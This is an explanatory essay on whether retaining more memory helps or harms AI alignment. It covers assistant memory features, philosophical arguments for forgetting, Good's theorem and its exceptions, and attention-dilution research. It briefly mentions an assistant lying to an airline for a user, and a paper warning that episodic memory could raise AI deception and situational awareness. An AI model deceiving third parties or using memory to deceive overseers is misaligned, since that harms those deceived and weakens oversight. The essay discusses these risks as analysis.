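# Is more memory always better for AI systems? How retaining everything can help or harm alignment

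## What the claim is, and what memory means in an AI system

Memory in an AI system is whatever lets an earlier event affect what the system does later. The first popular chatbots had very little memory. They ran on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, and each new conversation started without any information from earlier ones. Companies have since added ways to carry information from one conversation to the next. Developers of AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision, have done the same for work that lasts days or weeks. Most people see this as a clear improvement, since a system that remembers more should repeat fewer mistakes and questions.

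A minority view is that this can go too far, and that a system which kept everything would reason worse, hold less steadily to its values and treat people worse than one that forgot. This is a claim about alignment, which is how far an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers, its users and the people it affects would endorse. Alignment differs from competence. An assistant that gets a cheap fare by lying to the airline about a passenger's age has done the job well and may delight the passenger, but the airline would not endorse what it did. Memory could plausibly push alignment either way. An assistant needs a record of a wish to respect it, but a flawless record can also lead it to act for years on a remark its user regretted the next morning.

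### Where a language model keeps its past

The oldest location for memory is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the model can produce about cooking in general comes from them. In an ordinary chatbot, the weights don't change during a conversation, although the company may train on it later. Further training can overwrite old learning with new, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rice University's business school describes a monograph in which Yueyang Liu and co-authors at Stanford argue that systems with limited memory and computing power should not try to keep everything, and should prioritize "durable knowledge".

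The context window is the text a language model can take into account at one time, including the user's latest message, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, and any attached documents. When a task outgrows the window, software can replace the history with a summary so that work can continue. Engineers call this context compaction. Anything the summary leaves out no longer affects the work, even if a full log is still stored on disk.

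The last kind of memory is the memory store, a record outside the weights that software writes during use and reads back in later sessions. It may be a list of sentences, a folder of notes or a database. *Digital Life Project* (2023) describes a fairly elaborate one for animated characters. It holds "events" that the character perceived and "thoughts" the character generated about them. Each entry has keywords, a score from 1 to 9 for poignancy and a count of how often the software has fetched it.

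### One fact, from message to dinner

Suppose a woman planning her week's meals tells an assistant that she is vegetarian. AI companies often use this example. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), which announced a new memory system for ChatGPT, uses it to explain stored preferences, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as something a user might save.

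During the conversation, her sentence stays in the context window, so nothing needs to be saved. To keep the fact after the conversation ends, software has to store it, usually through memory extraction, which turns a conversation into a few short statements. This step loses part of what she said. If she said that she is vegetarian except at her grandmother's table, or that she is trying it for a month, the store may hold only "User is vegetarian".

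A record that a user doesn't eat fish can remain intact in storage but become wrong when she starts eating it. OpenAI acknowledges that individual memories in its earlier system tended to become outdated and were eventually wrong or irrelevant.

When she asks months later for somewhere to eat on Friday, the system has to retrieve the record and put it in the model's prompt. *Digital Life Project* uses a broadly typical method. Software converts descriptions of the current situation and of each stored item into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity), a rough measure of similarity in meaning. It scores each item by combining that figure with a forgetting rate, based on the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's curve for the decay of human memory. The few items with the highest scores go into the prompt, and the rest stay in the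 store without affecting that answer. A request for a restaurant will probably match a record about diet, but a request for "something nice for Mum's birthday" might not.

After retrieval, the model still has to produce an answer that fits the record. *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (Windows Report, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores for its own product. ChatGPT scored 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026 for following users' preferences, lower than its 67.9% and 82.8% for recalling facts about them. The scores do not show at which step the failures arose, but even the 2026 result suggests that ChatGPT still often missed users' preferences.

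The main assistants of late 2026 all store a selection of information from users' chats. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. It now relies mainly on "dreaming", OpenAI's name for a background process that draws on many past chats to build and revise a summary of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the feature does not retain every detail or search the user's history for every response. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude saves separate topics during a chat and can also search old chats on request. By default, it leaves out sensitive matters such as health, religion and politics. Google's privacy notes for Gemini (2026) describe "personalised insights" drawn from past chats, and state that the underlying activity is deleted automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise.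 Gemini users can also edit a summary of what the system holds about them, though *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that this feature was still reaching subscribers in the United States in November.

### Keeping everything and weighing everything equally

ChatGPT's settings include an option labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI explains that choosing it reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the source. Much of the argument about AI memory depends on whether people mean the stored record or its influence on later responses.

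Perfect retention means that no stored record is lost or degraded. Equal-weight recall is a stronger condition, in which every stored record influences each decision equally, whatever its age or relevance. Suppose a store holds n records, and each has a share of the influence on a decision, with the shares adding up to 1. Perfect retention requires all n records to still exist but allows any shares, while equal-weight recall sets every share at 1/n. This is a simplification, because real records interact.

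If a system stores 1,000 records and weights them all equally, the woman's diet has a thousandth of the influence on where she eats on Friday, the same as her printer's model number. If the software instead retrieves only the five most relevant records, the other 995 have no influence on this decision and her diet may account for most of it, yet the system has lost nothing. The objection that important facts would drown among trivial ones therefore applies to equal-weight recall, but not to a system that keeps everything and retrieves well. Deleting records doesn't fix equal weighting either. If 900 of the 1,000 were deleted at random and both the diet and the printer records survived, they would still have equal influence.

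Other complaints need only retention. A thief who copies the store learns what is in it however rarely the software used it.

Writers outside computer science have made similar distinctions. In moral philosophy, *The Importance of Forgetting* (Basu, 2022) distinguishes "no-trace forgetting" from "archival forgetting" and "siloing". Judging by the names, only no-trace forgetting leaves nothing behind. *Superintelligent AI and the Right to Be Forgotten* (Chang, 2026) proposes a legal rule of "functional forgetting", which would allow a system to keep information internally but bar that information from influencing its output.

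### Boyle's argument for forgetful machines

The best-known short case against total memory is *Why AI Must Learn to Forget* (2022), by the philosopher Ali Boyle. She argues that machines which never forgot would be "both socially dangerous and cognitively inefficient". She grants that forgetting looks like a defect, because it inconveniences other people, can suggest that they did not matter much to us, and seems to be a failure to do the one thing memory is for. She doubts that anyone could build an infallible memory, since any finite system can store and process only so much, but she mainly argues that building one would be a mistake even if it were possible.

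The social half of the argument starts with forgetting among people. Boyle draws on Basu, who holds that we often have a duty to forget, and that you cannot truly forgive someone while the wrong is still "at the forefront of your mind". We also ought not to keep things we learn in ways that violate someone's privacy. Boyle thinks both problems get worse with machines, because AI systems already hold a great deal of personal data and exert control over people's lives.

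For the cognitive half, she turns to another philosopher, Kirk Michaelian. He argues that memory has to retrieve as well as store, and that retrieval gets harder as the store fills with records nobody will need. A good memory system therefore discards uninteresting records first.

Some of these arguments concern what a system retains, and others concern what influences it. The privacy worry is about retention, so better ranking of records would not resolve it. Forgiveness seems to be mostly about influence, since a wrong stored in an archive nobody opens is not at the forefront of anyone's mind. Michaelian links the two by arguing that keeping too much damages retrieval, though how much depends on the search. Software can search a far larger store than a person could, but a larger store also contains more records that look relevant and aren't. In an essay published in November 2022, about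 two weeks before ChatGPT was released, Boyle argues from human memory and from what a well-designed mind would need, without measurements of AI systems.

Some engineers now treat much the same conclusion as settled. *Selective Forgetting* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, reports a "consistent finding" across several fields that effective memory needs selective retention rather than endless accumulation. As support, it lists that human memories fade, that neural networks overwrite what they learned (catastrophic forgetting), and that researchers have methods for deliberately removing information from a model. These examples show that forgetting happens or that engineers can cause it, but not that it helps, and catastrophic forgetting is listed because it is harmful.

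*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) raises a worry almost opposite to Boyle's point about inefficiency. It covers memory for particular past events and warns of deception, retention of knowledge, improved situational awareness (a system's grasp of its own circumstances) and unpredictability. At least the first three of these dangers grow if the memory works well, since an agent overwhelmed by its own records would, for example, be poor at deception.

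### The hypothesis in its sharpest form

*Perfect Memory Might Be Anti-Alignment* (RobD, 2025) claims that an AI system with "perfect and equal weight recall" may never form a moral anchor and may stall in endless cross-checking of its own past. A self-described hobbyist using the name RobD submitted the draft in August 2025 to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI alignment takes place. The moderators rejected it, citing insufficient quality and their rule against text that leans on language models. They also thought it looked like the work of someone whom an agreeable chatbot had persuaded that his idea was better than it was. RobD says he wrote it himself and consulted a GPT model on structure and proofreading. The draft reports no experiment or simulation and ends by asking whether somebody else would run some, so it is not evidence that perfect memory harms alignment.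 It is useful because it states the hypothesis more exactly than more respectable sources do and makes predictions.

RobD describes five ways in which total recall would fail:

- If nothing fades, nothing stands out, and values need contrast to form.
- Reasoning stalls. Abstraction works by dropping detail, and a system whose details never lose weight keeps reopening the case.
- Moral commitments never set, because every old doubt remains as present as the conviction that once overcame it.
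- Relationships turn brittle, since the system replays each past slight and cannot forgive.
- The system's identity fragments, with all its earlier selves equally alive. RobD compares the result to a museum.

Most of the problems on this list arise only if the system gives every memory equal weight. An old doubt does not crowd out a conviction if the software ranks the doubt four-hundredth. The failure to forgive, however, does not depend on equal weighting. If Ann cheated an agent last spring, a good relevance filter will retrieve that record the next time she proposes a deal. Selective retrieval solves the agent's problem in the printer example, but it may bring back a grudge more reliably.

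The draft then makes four predictions:

1. Long-context agents whose memories do not decay will converge on stable values more slowly than identical agents whose less salient memories fade, even when both do equally well on tests of capability.
2. In simulations with several agents, a "forgiveness function", which lowers the weight of past offences over time unless something reinforces them, will produce better long-run cooperation than perfect recall of every offence.
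3. Letting a judgement settle into a default after enough reinforcement will reduce pointless oscillation. It will not make the system harder for people to correct, provided that explicit triggers can reopen the question.
4. In noisy environments where decisions cannot wait, agents with perfect recall will show more hedging (spreading belief or action over several options instead of committing to one) and less decisive action.

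RobD believed that hardly anyone had studied forgetting as a way to help keep values stable, though he said he might have missed something. He had missed at least some related work. Boyle had made the social case for forgetting three years earlier, *Digital Life Project* had given its characters a forgetting curve, and Seth Herd, who writes on alignment, had argued that memory changes the alignment problem.

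An agent could keep everything and ignore most of it. RobD anticipates a version of this objection, that perfect memory could still weight things differently, and replies, "Then it's not equal-weight recall." This reply narrows his claim to systems that give every memory equal weight. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude select what to use, and even inside the context window a language model gives some passages far more weight than others. His own proposed design includes a "cold archive" that holds old records for deliberate lookup and keeps them out of daily decisions. That archive could be complete, so his remedy is compatible with perfect retention, even though the draft's title suggests otherwise.

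The predictions are broader than the defended claim, which makes them more useful. Researchers can test the prediction about slow convergence on existing systems, because an agent that carries its whole transcript in a long context window has memory without decay, even though it lacks equal-weight recall. They would first need a measure of value convergence, which the draft doesn't give. Measuring speed alone would not be enough, because an agent that settled quickly on bad values would pass. RobD anticipates the charge of dogmatism and answers it with his reopening triggers, which include signs of novelty and intervention by human overseers, but he doesn't say how strong a signal must be to unsettle a conviction.

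## Why extra information cannot hurt an ideal agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that reasons correctly should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. This well-known result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, also applies to memory, because an agent's own records are evidence. It is nearly the opposite of Boyle and RobD's view that a mind can remember too much. If memory harms a real system, the system must be failing to meet one of the proof's conditions.

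### A guess with and without a record

Suppose an agent has to guess whether the world is in state A, which has probability 0.6, or state B, which has probability 0.4. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. With no other information, the agent should always guess A, which gives an average score of 0.60.

Now suppose the agent has a stored record that shows the true state 80% of the time, whichever state that is. If the record shows B, either the state is B and the record is right (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), or the state is A and the record is wrong (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12). B is more likely, so the agent should guess B. If the record shows A, the agent has even more reason to guess A. It therefore follows the record every time and earns 0.80.

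A record that is right only 55% of the time is too weak to change the guess. It correctly shows B with probability 0.22 and wrongly shows B with probability 0.27, so A is still the better guess when the record shows B. The agent should therefore guess A whatever the record shows, and it earns 0.60, as it would with no record. If it always followed the record, it would earn 0.55.

| | Record shows A | Record shows B | Average earnings |
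|---|---|---|---|
| 80% record, guess A | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 80% record, guess B | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 55% record, guess A | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 55% record, guess B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The agents that earn 0.55 and 0.60 have stored the same information. The first earns 0.05 less because it gives a weak record too much weight.

Weak records can still be worth keeping. If the agent has three independent 55% records and all three show B, then B is more likely than A (0.067 against 0.055). The agent earns about 0.61 by guessing B in that case and A otherwise. But if the three records are copies of one remark, they contain no more evidence than the remark did. An agent that mistook them for independent records would guess B whenever they showed B, and would again earn 0.55.

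### Good's proof

The general proof uses the same arithmetic as the table. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets it out in full. Call the possible states H₁, H₂ and so on, and the possible pieces of evidence E₁, E₂ and so on. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility (how good the result is for the agent) of act j in state i. For each act and each piece of evidence, define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

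In the example, these are the numbers in the two middle columns of the table. An agent that decides without looking has to use one act whatever the evidence would have been, so the best it can expect is the highest row total, maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks first can choose the best act in each column and then add up the columns, which gives Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The theorem follows because

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

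An agent that looks at the evidence can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking, so it can't expect to do worse than an agent that doesn't look. It expects to do strictly better unless the same act is best whatever evidence turns up, as with the 55% record.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on all the evidence he already has to one based on part of it. This is a question about memory, because the bettor has no new evidence to gather. Good replied that we can treat what we already know as a record, and consulting the record as a new observation. It is then worthwhile to keep consulting the record until we have used all of it, provided that doing so takes practically no time or other resources. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to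 an agent that retrieves observations from its own history. It proves that adding observations to the retrieved set never lowers the expected value of the best action.

These claims are all about averages. In the example, the 80% record turns a correct guess into a wrong one 12% of the time, when the state is A and the record shows B. It turns a wrong guess into a correct one 32% of the time, so the agent guesses correctly 20 percentage points more often overall.

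The averages also depend on the agent's own probabilities. If the agent believes a record is right 80% of the time when it is right only 55% of the time, it will expect to earn 0.80 but earn 0.55. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave separate arguments for expected and actual gains in 1931. As Torsell reconstructs them, one shows that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much as a less-informed one, if her probabilities match how often events occur. The other doesn't require that condition, but it shows only that she expects to win at least as much.

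### Why a summary is never better than the original

Blackwell's theorem extends the idea to comparing two records. David Blackwell developed it in *Comparison of Experiments* and later work, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the modern statement. One source is at least as informative as another if every agent that reasons correctly can do at least as well with it, whatever the agent's goal. The theorem shows that this holds exactly when adding random noise to the first source could produce the second. For example, you can turn the 80% record into a 55% record by reversing what it shows at random, five times in twelve. No ideal agent would therefore prefer the 55% record, whatever the stakes.

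Memory extraction and context compaction both make a shorter text from a longer one. If the software works only from the original, the shorter text cannot contain more information about the world than the original. An ideal agent would therefore never do better with "User is vegetarian" than with the whole conversation, which includes the exception she makes when she eats at her grandmother's. Two summaries of the same conversation cannot always be ranked this way. If one includes the user's diet and the other includes her job, which is more useful depends on whether she asks about dinner or a job application.

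Engineers summarize because reading the original takes time and computing power and because their models may handle a short text better, but neither reason would apply to an ideal agent.

### What the proof takes for granted

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" and then goes through the proof's assumptions. Five assumptions matter most for an AI system with a memory.

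- The agent weights evidence correctly. It has to update its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, adds that it must also be certain in advance that it will do both. He imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to skip the experiment. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that there are good reasons to be uncertain about one's own updating, and that rationality can then require an agent to refuse free and relevant information.
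- Storage and search are free. An agent that reads 1,000 records before choosing a restaurant has spent time and computing power that the proof counts as zero.
- The agent has a correct model of how the world changes. A record that was right 80% of the time last year may be right only 55% of the time now, and the agent has to know that in order to discount it properly. Looking must not change the facts either. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
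- Other agents do not react. *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* explains that standard economic models leave no real room for wanting not to know, as long as a person can look at the data privately and process it perfectly at no cost. If rivals can see what an agent has learned and respond to it, the information may leave the agent worse off.
- Recall leaves the agent's values unchanged. The same utilities appear on both sides of Good's inequality. If rereading an old quarrel makes an agent want revenge, the act it then chooses may be best by its new values and bad by the values it had before it looked.

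### Agents with a reason not to look

Some agents should turn down free information even though they reason well at every step. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study an agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time. The agent can consume something now that affects its later welfare by an unknown amount, and can learn that amount for free.

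Suppose a smoker knows that tomorrow she will count future harm at only half its true size. A cigarette gives her 10 units of pleasure and causes either 15 or 30 units of harm, with equal probability. If she doesn't know which, she will expect 22.5 units of harm tomorrow, halve it to 11.25, and decide not to smoke. If she learns that the harm is 15, she will halve it to 7.5 and smoke, which leaves her 5 units worse off as she counts harm today. If she learns that it is 30, she still won't smoke. The free information therefore brings an expected loss of 2.5 units, so today she should avoid it. In their own model, Carrillo and Mariotti find that the agent's successive selves are better off in outcomes with this kind of chosen ignorance than with complete learning.

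The smoker's problem is that she can't bind her later self. Caution can cause a similar problem. Some agents use a range of probabilities when they don't know the odds, and judge each option by the worst case in the range. Suppose such an agent can pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. Its expected gain is 0.10, so it would buy the ticket. Before it buys, someone flips a second coin of completely unknown bias and offers to tell the agent whether the two coins match. If they match, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's bias towards heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they don't match, the range is just as wide. Either way, the worst case is now a loss of 0.40, so the agent refuses a ticket it would have bought without the information.

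Statisticians call this widening of the range "dilation". *When Ignorance Is Bliss* argues that such agents are sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision theories.

The agent could avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to buy the ticket whatever it heard. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a related result for single decisions. Free information cannot have negative value for a cautious agent that can ignore it, but it can if the agent has to act on what it learned. Good's proof also requires that an agent that looks can still choose as if it had not looked.

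Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) whether a rational agent would ever pay not to have information. It could if it treated every whole number as equally likely, which is ruled out by the theorem's requirement of "countably additive proper priors", listed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). Suppose such an agent thinks that either of two unknown whole numbers is equally likely to be larger. Once it sees the first number, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first and infinitely many are larger. It knows beforehand that this will happen whatever number it sees, so it would pay to avoid looking if a bookmaker were waiting to take its bet. A computer with a finite store of records is unlikely to face this problem, but it may well have trouble ignoring what it has read.

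### The absent-minded driver

Losing memory can also make an agent worse off. In game theory, an agent has perfect recall if it remembers every choice it has made and everything it knew when it made each one. Perfect recall is a stronger condition than perfect retention because it requires that the agent can use this information when it acts.

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who has to take the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and passing both exits leads to a motel worth 1. The two exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

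A driver with perfect recall would get 4. The absent-minded driver has to do the same thing at both exits, so he gets 0 if he plans to turn off and 1 if he plans to keep going. If he instead chooses at random, keeping going with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. Remembering whether he has already passed an exit would therefore raise his expected payoff by 8/3.

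Forgetting also seems to upset his plans. Suppose he decides in the bar to keep going, and then reaches an exit. He thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off appears to be worth 2, while keeping to the plan is worth only 1. He now wants to change his mind, though he has learned nothing and his preferences are the same. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, and that there is no inconsistency under careful analysis. Both sides agree that the problem comes from imperfect recall.

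Piccione and Rubinstein note that a driver could have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still be unable to infer that he is at the seventeenth. An AI agent with a complete log could likewise fail to work out which steps of a task it had finished.

### Doing well with very little memory

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent with a tiny memory can decide which of two hypotheses is true from a long series of independent observations. The agent has only m memory states, so it can't keep the observations themselves. Each new observation may move it from one state to another.

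Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, and each observation points to the true one with probability r. For an agent with m memory states, Hellman and Cover's lowest possible long-run error rate is then 1 / (1 + (r / (1 − r))^(m − 1)). If r is 80%, an agent with two states is wrong 20% of the time at best, which it can achieve by remembering only the latest observation. With three states it can get arbitrarily close to 5.9%, and with five to 0.4%. If an agent could keep a full count of its observations, its error rate would approach zero as they accumulated.

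With three states, the agent does best by ignoring most of the evidence against the hypothesis it currently favours. Picture the states in a row, with A at one end, B at the other and "undecided" in the middle. Each observation can move the agent one step towards the hypothesis it supports. If the agent always moves this way, and guesses at random when undecided, it is wrong about 14% of the time. To get close to 5.9%, it has to respond to contrary evidence at either end only rarely, and at random. *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata* (Samaniego, 1975) describes the general form of this design, with moves only between neighbouring states and randomness only at the two ends. Crossing from one end to the other takes two steps, and when r is 80% each step towards the truth is four times as likely as a step away from it. A crossing to the correct end is therefore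 16 times as likely as a crossing to the wrong one. Because the agent rarely leaves an end, it also spends almost no time undecided, when it could only guess.

Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studies a decision-maker with a similar limit who may have to stop and choose at any time. Wilson finds that the best possible use of a small memory can produce stickiness, confirmation bias and belief polarization, in which people who see the same evidence move further apart. The three-state agent illustrates how disagreement can persist. Two copies that start at opposite ends can see the same mixed evidence and both stay where they are for a long time.

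More memory still helps these agents. In a supplement to the paper, Wilson proves that under a stated condition one extra memory state strictly raises the best achievable payoff. But a good rule can matter far more than memory size. Hellman and Cover (1971) prove in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any memory size, there are problems on which every deterministic rule with that much memory does little better than a coin toss, while a randomized rule with only two states is almost always right.

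These results give some support to RobD's idea that judgements should harden into defaults, but only for an agent with limited memory. Suppose an agent has kept 1,000 independent observations of a fixed fact, each right 55% of the time. It should give them all equal weight, which is what RobD warns against. If 550 support the truth and 450 oppose it, the odds in favour of the truth are about 500 million to one, so the agent is almost certain even though it still gives the 450 opposing observations full weight. Equal weighting is a mistake when records differ in reliability or relevance, when some are copies of others, or when the world has changed since the agent stored them.

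### Could a perfect memory simply weight things differently?

RobD anticipated this objection, which succeeds as far as storage is concerned. An agent that keeps everything can copy whatever a forgetful agent would do by ignoring the records the other agent lost, so under the five assumptions it can't expect to do worse. The objection doesn't defeat Boyle's argument about efficiency, because she denies that search is free.

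The objection does not help an agent that weights its records badly. Suppose an agent has a record that is right 80% of the time for half of its decisions and one that is right 55% of the time for the other half, and it always follows the record. It earns 0.675 on average. Deleting every record would lower that to 0.60, but deleting only the 55% records would raise it to 0.70, which is also what the agent would earn if it kept every record and weighted them correctly.

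Deleting the right records, however, requires knowing which ones are weak, and anyone who knows that could mark them as weak instead. Marking is enough if the system can read a doubtful record without acting on it. If it can't, deletion is safer, but it also loses the stronger evidence that several weak, independent records provide when they agree.

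## What extra memory adds to capability, and where crowding stops the gain

Memory makes a large difference to today's agents when a task depends on earlier events. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this on simulated jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay it in a later session that doesn't give the amount. Agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks, as the design intended. With memory, they succeeded at 55% to 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the job and the type of memory. Agents without memory succeeded at 83% to 100% of tasks that didn't depend on an earlier session, so they could do the work itself.

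The gain is smaller when an agent can manage without memory. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent stored records of 100 tasks and then attempted 50 new ones. It solved 47 with the records and 39 without them, and the records roughly halved the number of steps it took.

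The form of an AI system's memory can matter as much as having one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the second setup still reached 96.7% with the model's reasoning effort set to "none". The setups differ in more than one way, and the second also used compaction, which drops detail, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from retaining more.

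Memory systems designed for chat don't necessarily help with other work. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these systems transfer poorly to coding and web navigation. *AMA-Bench* (2026) attributes weak results on agents' records partly to similarity-based searches that miss causal links. The paper's own memory system beat the alternatives but answered only 57.22% of the questions correctly.

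### How a relevant record gets crowded out

Good's theorem implies that an ideal agent would lose nothing by reading its whole history, but a language model can lose a great deal, partly because of how its attention heads work. These components control how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step. A head scores each piece by how well it matches what the model needs at that point. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 using the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all.

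Suppose there are n items, and the one relevant item scores d points higher than each of the others, which all score the same. The relevant item's weight is

e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

If d is 0, the head doesn't distinguish the relevant item from the rest, so each item gets a weight of 1/n, which is equal-weight recall. If d is 5, the relevant item's weight depends heavily on n.

| Number of items | Weight of the relevant item if d = 5 | d needed for a weight of 0.60 |
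|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |

In every row, the relevant item has 148 times the weight of any other item. At 10,000 items, the other items together still hold 98.5% of the weight and crowd it out. Researchers call this attention dilution.

Near misses lower the relevant item's weight more than irrelevant items do. If ten of the 99 other items in the first row score only one point below the relevant one, its weight drops from 0.60 to 0.19. Each near miss takes as much weight as about 55 irrelevant items. A few dozen old remarks about restaurants could therefore interfere with a question about dinner more than hundreds of remarks about printers.

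In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a small model they had trained to find which of the documents in its context window answers a question. With 500 documents, the right one supplied 91% of the output of a key attention layer, and the model found it 95.8% of the time. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens (words and parts of words), those figures fell to 1% and 0.2%. The layer's output was still about two-thirds as strong, but nearly all of it came from the wrong documents.

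This model had trained on only 256 documents at a time, which probably made the collapse worse. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, also fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. A conventional search system fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it scores each document separately and has no shared attention to dilute. The researchers had chosen wrong documents that resembled right answers, and the larger collections contained more of them. These documents therefore caused some of the loss, which better attention alone would not remove.

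### How models and software limit crowding

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of items. Going from 100 items to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, so a relevant item's score advantage of 5 becomes 10 and its weight rises from 0.60 to 0.69. For a weaker match, an advantage of 4 becomes 8, but the weight still falls from 0.36 to 0.23.

*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that its model handled longer texts poorly without attention scaling, fairly well with a fixed scaling factor, and best with a factor that grew with position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different attention heads need different amounts of scaling. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the right amount depends on how many competing tokens have scores close to the highest.

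Another approach gives weak matches no weight. Softmax gives every item some weight, so if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weights must spread out as the text grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, so a head can stay focused however much irrelevant text surrounds it. Gollapudi and colleagues got a similar effect by having their model shortlist 256 documents partway through its calculation. This raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to 18.8%, while logarithmic scaling raised it to about 17%. Both are close to the conventional search system's 20.2%.

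Developers can also keep most of the record out of the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of Codex, its coding tool, in which the model keeps notes as each context window fills and can search the earlier windows. If the notes omit a test result, the model can still find it by searching, and the result doesn't compete for attention until then.

### Finding a fact and reasoning with it

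A model can find the right fact and still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that had the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model was asked to recite each problem and, separately, to solve it. It recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions perfectly, about as many as without the essays, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

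Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. Dilution can't explain this, because masked text receives no attention. The researchers suggest that training leaves models biased towards some positions in the text. The larger commercial models of the time mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blanks, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and Google's Gemini 2.0 gained about 6.

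A simple change recovered much of the loss. The model first recited the relevant facts from the long text, then solved the problem in a new prompt with only those facts and the question. This raised the score of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on the mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of padding. The method only works if the model can find the facts in the long text.

Models tested in 2026 still have both kinds of problem. According to *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end of a 64,000-token text but only 8% of those placed in the middle. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred distracting tokens cut the average length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by half. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solved a mathematics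 problem to learn which item to look up, then often copied the item incorrectly, even when the researchers supplied the start of the line.

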